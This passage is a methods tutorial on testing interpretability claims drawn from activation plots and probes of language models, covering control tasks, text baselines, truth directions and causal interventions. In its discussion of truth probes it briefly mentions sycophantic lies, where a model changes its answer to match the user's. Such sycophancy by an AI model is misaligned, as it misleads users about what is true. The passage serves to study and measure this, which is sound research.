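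When a plot shows a network's own classes, the held-out examples must be new to the network as well as to the method that chose the axes, because training fits the network's activations to its training examples. In one of the networks that Müller and colleagues trained with label smoothing, a class formed a very tight cluster on training images but spread towards the centre of the plot on new ones. Li and colleagues found that the colours in their CIFAR-10 plots were more mixed for test images than for training images. In the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network that Hoyt and Owen studied, the class clouds overlapped near the centre only for test images.

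## Judging an interpretability claim from a plot

Held-out data and shuffled labels show whether a separation on a plot is real. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that a layer represents a concept linearly, that it lacks the concept, or that the model uses it. Each of these claims needs its own test. The published plots discussed below all come from ordinary PCA, a closely related matrix factorisation, or the nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP, but the tests only need activations, so they work equally well with sparse PCA.

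### "The concept is linearly present"

The researcher also needs a control with arbitrary labels, because a classifier can reach high held-out accuracy on meaningless labels. This applies whether the evidence is a line that separates held-out dots or a probe on the full activations.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so memorising works on held-out data too.

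Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the selectivity of the probe:

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network can learn nearly any labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

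For statements about cities, the equivalent control would give each city an arbitrary label and apply it to every statement about that city. If the researcher puts all the statements about a city in either the training set or the test set, memorising cities no longer helps and accuracy on the control falls to chance. A grouped split therefore removes much of the need for this control.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task allows it only one label, so the best possible model for the control only memorises each word's label. More recent controls target the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which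 hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

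Random labels can't reveal whether the wording of the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is the best score that simple features of the text achieve without the model, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

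Garg used short sequences of characters and words to compute floors for several well-known studies. For probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and economic status, the floor was 0.92 to 0.98 and the published probes scored 0.94 to 0.98. The conversations came from role-play in which the user's words revealed the attribute, so the probe scores can't show whether the model represents it. On the number comparisons that Marks and Tegmark used, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", the floor was 0.97 to 0.99, but it was near chance on most of their other data sets.

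*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* tested linear probes on three models and four data sets, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on held-out data. It offers PCA plots as confirmation, and these show that the distinction between hallucinated and non-hallucinated outputs is among the largest sources of variation in the plotted layers. But the plots are not independent evidence, because they use the same activations and labels as the probes.

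The controls that the study leaves out matter more. It reports no arbitrary-label control, no probe tested on a different data set, and no baseline computed from the text alone. A text baseline would be especially useful for HaluEval-QA, where GPT-style models generated the false answers. On that data set, a simple measure of how widely attention spreads in the first block distinguishes true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. The paper's explanation is that attention concentrates when the supplied evidence supports an answer, but differences in writing style could contribute. The layer reported for each data set is also the one that scored best on a test set of about 80 answers, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

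Lee's study of contradictions and paradoxes has a weaker result but better controls. Lee kept each statement in the same part of the split as its paraphrases and its coherent counterpart. The probe's best balanced accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used only token count and at most 0.52 for classifiers that used words or characters. Lee also shuffled the labels within each family of statements 1,999 times. No shuffle matched the real result, which stayed significant after correcting for the 35 depths tested (P = 0.0175). Lee describes the PCA plots as illustrations and draws no conclusion about separability from them.

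### "The concept is absent"

Overlap on two axes can't support this claim, as the earlier examples of hidden concepts showed. To check how much a plot leaves out, a researcher can remove the plotted components from the activations and train a probe on the rest. Marks and Tegmark did this for their curated statements and found almost no linear information about truth left after removing the first few ordinary principal components, so a plot of those components was a good summary for that data. They warn that on more varied text, the leading components tend to capture other things, such as sentence structure.

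A probe that fails on the full activations is better evidence of absence than an overlapping plot, but it may simply have had too few examples. Consider the constructed noise example again, with 4,096 coordinates and 50 training examples per class, and suppose that the class means really are 2 standard deviations apart. A classifier that knew the true direction would be right $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, of the time. Along the difference of means estimated from 100 examples, the expected gap for new points is only

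$$\frac{2^2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2 \times 4096/50}} \approx 0.31,$$

which gives an accuracy of about 56%. On a small test set, this would look like chance.

A researcher can measure a probe's sensitivity by randomly dividing examples of one class into two groups, adding a fixed vector to the activations of one group, and finding the shortest vector that the probe can detect. A null result from the probe can then support the narrower claim that there is no linear distinction larger than that vector.

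### "The representation is nonlinear"

UMAP and t-SNE are nonlinear methods designed to keep neighbouring points together. They often show clear clusters where PCA shows no clear separation, but this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is nonlinear.

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) gave six small chat models harmful and harmless prompts, reduced the activations with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and measured how well the two kinds of prompt separated. Their measure scales each axis to the same spread, then subtracts the average distance between classes from the average distance within them. It runs from 0 for complete overlap to about −1 for perfect clusters. The best layers scored −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. They concluded from these results that refusal is "inherently nonlinear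 and multidimensional", but they report no comparison between linear and nonlinear probes.

These scores are compatible with a perfectly linear distinction. In a constructed example, the first principal component separates two equally common classes completely, so that each class forms a vertical line on the plot. The second component follows a normal distribution unrelated to the class. On two axes, the average scaled distance is 0.56 within a class and 1.20 between classes, so the measure gives

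$$\frac{0.56 - 1.20}{\sqrt{2}} = -0.45.$$

This score is in the middle of the range that Hildebrandt and colleagues found for PCA, even though a single straight line classifies every example correctly. Two compact clusters on a diagonal would score −1. PCA puts such clusters side by side along its first axis, and the scaling then stretches the small vertical differences until they count as much as the horizontal gap. t-SNE and UMAP can place the clusters at any angle, so part of their advantage may come from how the plot is oriented.

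The other argument against a linear distinction is that the nonlinear plots showed sub-clusters. Suppose the harmful prompts cover five topics and the harmless ones another five, and each topic forms a tight cluster equally far from all the others. t-SNE would probably show ten separate groups. But by Cover's formula, a flat boundary in the full space can separate any five of these clusters from the other five, so the sub-clusters are compatible with a linear distinction. The plots' colours also show the kind of prompt, whereas a claim about refusal would need labels for whether the model refused.

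The direct test of linearity is to compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one on held-out activations and run the arbitrary-label control for both. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* makes this comparison but doesn't include the control. Its nonlinear probes never beat the linear ones by more than 0.01 AUROC, which is better evidence of linearity than its plots.

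Even a real advantage for nonlinear probes may depend on the choice of labels. In Garg's analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, a linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was right 74% of the time. This was worse than the 80% baseline from a rule that gave each disc the colour of the player who placed it and ignored flips. A nonlinear probe beat the baseline. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%. A square is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn. If the network represents owner and turn along separate directions, no flat boundary can separate black squares from white ones.

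### "It is this concept and not a correlate"

To distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it, a researcher needs data in which one occurs without the other. Marks and Tegmark's plots showed why. When they plotted statements about cities together with their negations, the direction from false to true in one set was roughly perpendicular to the direction in the other. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the two directions were almost opposite.

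They considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only directions for features that correlate with truth in each data set. It might represent the truth of each kind of statement separately. Or it might represent truth along with another feature whose correlation with truth changes from one data set to the next. They illustrate the last of these with two directions. Let truth lie along $(1, 1)$ and the other feature, perhaps the association between a city and a country, along $(-1, 1)$. In plain statements the two rise together, and the classes differ by

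$$(1, 1) + (-1, 1) = (0, 2).$$

In negated statements they move in opposite directions, and the classes differ by

$$(1, 1) - (-1, 1) = (2, 0).$$

These differences are perpendicular, although a single truth direction contributes to both. Averaging them gives $(1, 1)$, so training on both sets cancels the other feature. In practice, probes trained on statements and their opposites generalised better. Poulis and colleagues' finding about negation also fits this account, since the reversal they saw in early layers was gone by the middle layers.

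Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction tracked likely text instead of truth. They trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, and these probes were generally poor at telling true statements from false ones. Probes trained only on number comparisons were over 92% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Garg's floor strengthens this result. Text features learned from number comparisons scored 0.49 on the translations, while the published probes reached 0.97, which closes 94% of the gap between 0.49 and a perfect score. Wording can explain the probes' accuracy on number comparisons but not their transfer to translations.

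Later studies have found that such directions do not transfer between all tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven data sets, including trivia, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between the trivia data sets but mostly failed elsewhere. The cosine between two probes' weight vectors was usually below 0.5. They call this near-orthogonal, which overstates the result, since two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional layer they studied typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports smaller cosines. Across five models and three data sets, no pair of correctness directions had a cosine above 0.31, and the largest in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.10 in absolute value.

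Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which were as accurate as the dense ones. For most pairs of tasks, the coordinates they used overlapped by less than 15%. A sparse axis labeled "correctness" on the basis of biology questions may therefore not apply to arithmetic. However, training a sparse probe selects somewhat arbitrarily among correlated coordinates, so probes that use different coordinates can still be similar classifiers.

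The same caution applies to perpendicular directions. Suppose two neurons both have class means of 3 and −3, with independent noise of variance 1. Probes on each neuron alone have the weight vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose cosine is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation is the better comparison. For two weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$, it is

$$\frac{w_A^\top C\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top C\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top C\, w_B}},$$

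where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared the two measures in Llama-3.3-70B. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between data sets, and this correlation explained 98%.

With many such neurons, there are many perpendicular probes. Contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels, can find at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions of nearly equal accuracy in the older models UnifiedQA and GPT-J. In UnifiedQA, removing the best direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Even untrained random probes reached about 75% on some easy data sets if the researcher could swap the two answers. Removing the difference of means, however, reduced every probe to chance accuracy. The two-neuron example shows how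 both results can happen. Removing the direction $(1, 0)$ leaves the second neuron intact, but removing $(1, 1)$ leaves only the difference between the neurons, which has the same mean in both classes. A plot that separates true from false along one axis therefore shows one direction that carries information about truth, and there may be many others.

Studies disagree about whether a general truth direction exists alongside the specialised ones. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other data sets. Training on several data sets raised the score on two of them by about 0.3 for Qwen2-7B, but hardly helped the older GPT-2 models. Ying and colleagues found that probes for five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked well on one another's data but failed to detect sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer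 to match the user's. They also found that a single probe trained on all of these data sets performed well on each, and concluded that general and specialised truth directions coexist.

Azizian and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture of tasks does not solve the problem, but their results differ less from those of Ying and colleagues than their conclusions do. Their probes did poorly when the training mixture left out the target task, and only slightly worse than specialised probes when it included the target. Ying and colleagues also trained their joint probe on every domain on which they tested it. As they note, it might be a sum of specialised directions, and Azizian and colleagues found that adding specialised probes together worked about as well as joint training. Distinguishing a general truth direction from a collection of specialised ones requires testing the probe on a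 kind of statement that was not used in training.

### "The model uses it"

A probe can't test this claim, however accurate it is, so researchers need to intervene on the activations.

Marks and Tegmark first had to find where to intervene. They gave LLaMA-13B a false statement about a Spanish word and asked whether it was true. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from a true version of the statement. The replacements that changed the answer fell into three groups, and one of these lay over the final words and punctuation of the statement in the early and middle layers. They added candidate truth directions to the activations there. Let $D$ be the probability of answering "true" minus the probability of answering "false". They measured the effect on false statements as

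$$\frac{D_{\text{changed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing happens and 1 if the model treats false statements exactly as it treats true ones. They subtracted the same directions from true statements and measured the effect in the same way:

| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
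| The same, with negated versions | Difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The strongest intervention moved the model from answering "true" with an average probability of 77% to answering "false" with 92%. This is good evidence that the activations along these directions affect its answers.

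The third row makes the result harder to interpret, because a direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely had 61% of the full effect on false statements, compared with 72% for the direction from statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark describe the effects of likely text as much smaller, which is true for logistic regression and in comparison with the best truth direction. Still, an intervention can change answers about truth using a direction that was never fitted to truth. Controls for interventions should therefore include directions for related concepts, as theirs did, along with random directions of the same length and a check on unrelated outputs.

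A direction that predicts truth well may also have little or no useful effect on the model's output. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along general and specialised truth directions and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. The specialised directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that only the specialised directions influence the output. But both effects are small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which these questions do not test.

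Interventions can mislead as well. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing activations along a chosen direction can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. Neuron 2 is always 0, but later layers would respond to it if it changed. A researcher takes the false activation $(-1, 0)$ and replaces its component along $(1, 1)$ with that of the true activation $(1, 0)$. The result is

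$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

Neither neuron transmits truth to the output in normal operation, but the intervention activates neuron 2 and changes the output, which makes the direction look like one the model uses for truth. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the practical examples come from particular choices in training and evaluation. The example still suggests checking whether the changed activations stay within the range that real inputs produce before trusting an intervention, since neuron 2 takes a value here that real inputs never produce.

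### Running the model on the plotted components

A plot is more relevant to a model's behaviour if the model still works when it receives only what the plot shows. The test replaces each activation $x$ with its projection onto the plotted plane,

$$x' = \mu + P(x - \mu),$$

and runs the rest of the network on $x'$. For sparse components that are not perpendicular, $P$ is the same corrected projection matrix as in the formula for explained variance.

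In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) applied this test with ordinary PCA to networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. They kept the first $k$ components at one layer, set the others to zero, transformed the result back and measured the error in the predicted binding energy. Relatively few components recovered most of the original performance. They treat this as evidence that the leading components are meaningful, since meaningless ones would have left a large gap in performance.

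An average error can hide the loss of a specific concept. If a concept determines the output for only 2% of inputs, a plane that omits it can still reproduce 98% of the outputs. The researcher should therefore run the test on inputs where the concept matters. Reversing the test, by removing the plane and keeping everything else, also helps. If the model works equally well without the plane, what the plot shows isn't necessary for the task.

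The result may also hold only for familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 types. They simplified the vectors that an attention layer compares to set its attention weights by keeping only the leading dimensions from a singular value decomposition. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The leading dimensions captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions that the new patterns required. The hard features that Lampinen and colleagues later hid in low-variance components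 could cause the same failure.

The effect also appeared in larger models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head to 16 dimensions preserved 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as little as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so not every change of data causes the problem. Simplification can also improve performance. The bracket model handled deep nesting slightly better when Friedman and colleagues forced all of a layer's attention onto its highest-scoring position. A component-only run therefore supports claims about inputs like the ones in the test.

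PCA can also create patterns that look meaningful. Kitouni and colleagues warn about phantom oscillations, waves that appear in principal components although the data contain none. Noise, small shifts between observations or smooth change along a sequence can all produce them. In this constructed example, the number 1 gets a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, and each number up to 1,000 gets the previous vector plus an independent random step. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along the sequence. The scores on the first two ordinary components are then close to multiples of

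$$\cos(\pi t) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(2\pi t) = 2\cos^2(\pi t) - 1,$$

so the dots form a neat parabola in numerical order. The two components explain about 61% and 15% of the variance. Someone could easily take the curve for a geometric representation of number, but all that the vectors have in common is that neighbours are similar.

Kitouni and colleagues' plots show proton and neutron numbers arranged in a spiral, which could be an artifact of PCA. They argue that the spiral is genuine because it includes features that phantom oscillations would not produce, such as a split between even and odd numbers. Their intervention is stronger evidence than the shape of the curve. They fitted a helix to the points, changed its dimensions and ran the network on the result. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount.

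### What an accuracy figure hides

Plots are still worth making because they can show problems that a single accuracy figure doesn't. Suppose a probe classifies 900 plain statements correctly and 100 negated statements incorrectly. Its accuracy is 90%, but a probe with 100 errors scattered near the boundary would have the same accuracy. If a plot marked the negated statements with a different symbol, they would appear together on the wrong side of the boundary, and the researcher would know to test how the probe handles negation.

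Several of the findings in this section began with an unexpected pattern in a plot. Marks and Tegmark saw that the truth directions of related data sets were perpendicular or opposite, and they then tested explanations for this. Lee's first component almost perfectly matched the length of the activation vector, a source of variation that was unrelated to the labels and that the probe's accuracy would not have revealed. When Azizian and colleagues plotted seven tasks together with t-SNE, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary. If the model answers some tasks correctly more often than others, a probe trained on such a mixture can use the task as a shortcut for predicting correctness.

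Plots also help researchers find errors in the data. If one dot labeled "false" lies deep inside the cluster of true statements, the label may be wrong, and the quickest check is to read the statement. A dot far from all the others may come from an empty input or the wrong token position. Sparse PCA has a small advantage here because each component uses only a few neurons, so the researcher can directly inspect the values behind an extreme score.

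Colouring the same points by class, sentence length, template, data source and whether the model answered correctly helps to find confounds. If the points separate more clearly by template than by whether the statement is true, the researcher should test the next probe on templates left out of its training data. Researchers can use these plots to form hypotheses, which they should then test on data not used in the plots.

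### What to report with the plot

Six items let readers judge most claims that accompany an activation plot. The values here are constructed examples for a sparse PCA plot:

- **Method and penalty:** sparse PCA with at most five neurons per axis and no neuron in both lists, fitted to centred, unscaled activations from layer 14 at the final full stop.
- **Explained variance:** 31% for the plotted plane, compared with 44% for the first two ordinary components.
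- **In-plane share of the probe:** 0.04 for the weight vector of a probe trained on all 4,096 coordinates.
- **Agreement of the line with the classifier:** 74% of held-out dots lie on the side that the full probe assigns to them.
- **Held-out accuracy:** 81% for a classifier trained on the two plotted scores, 96% for the full probe and 51% for the full probe with arbitrary labels.
- **Stability:** eight of the ten neurons appear in at least 90 of 100 refits on resampled templates.
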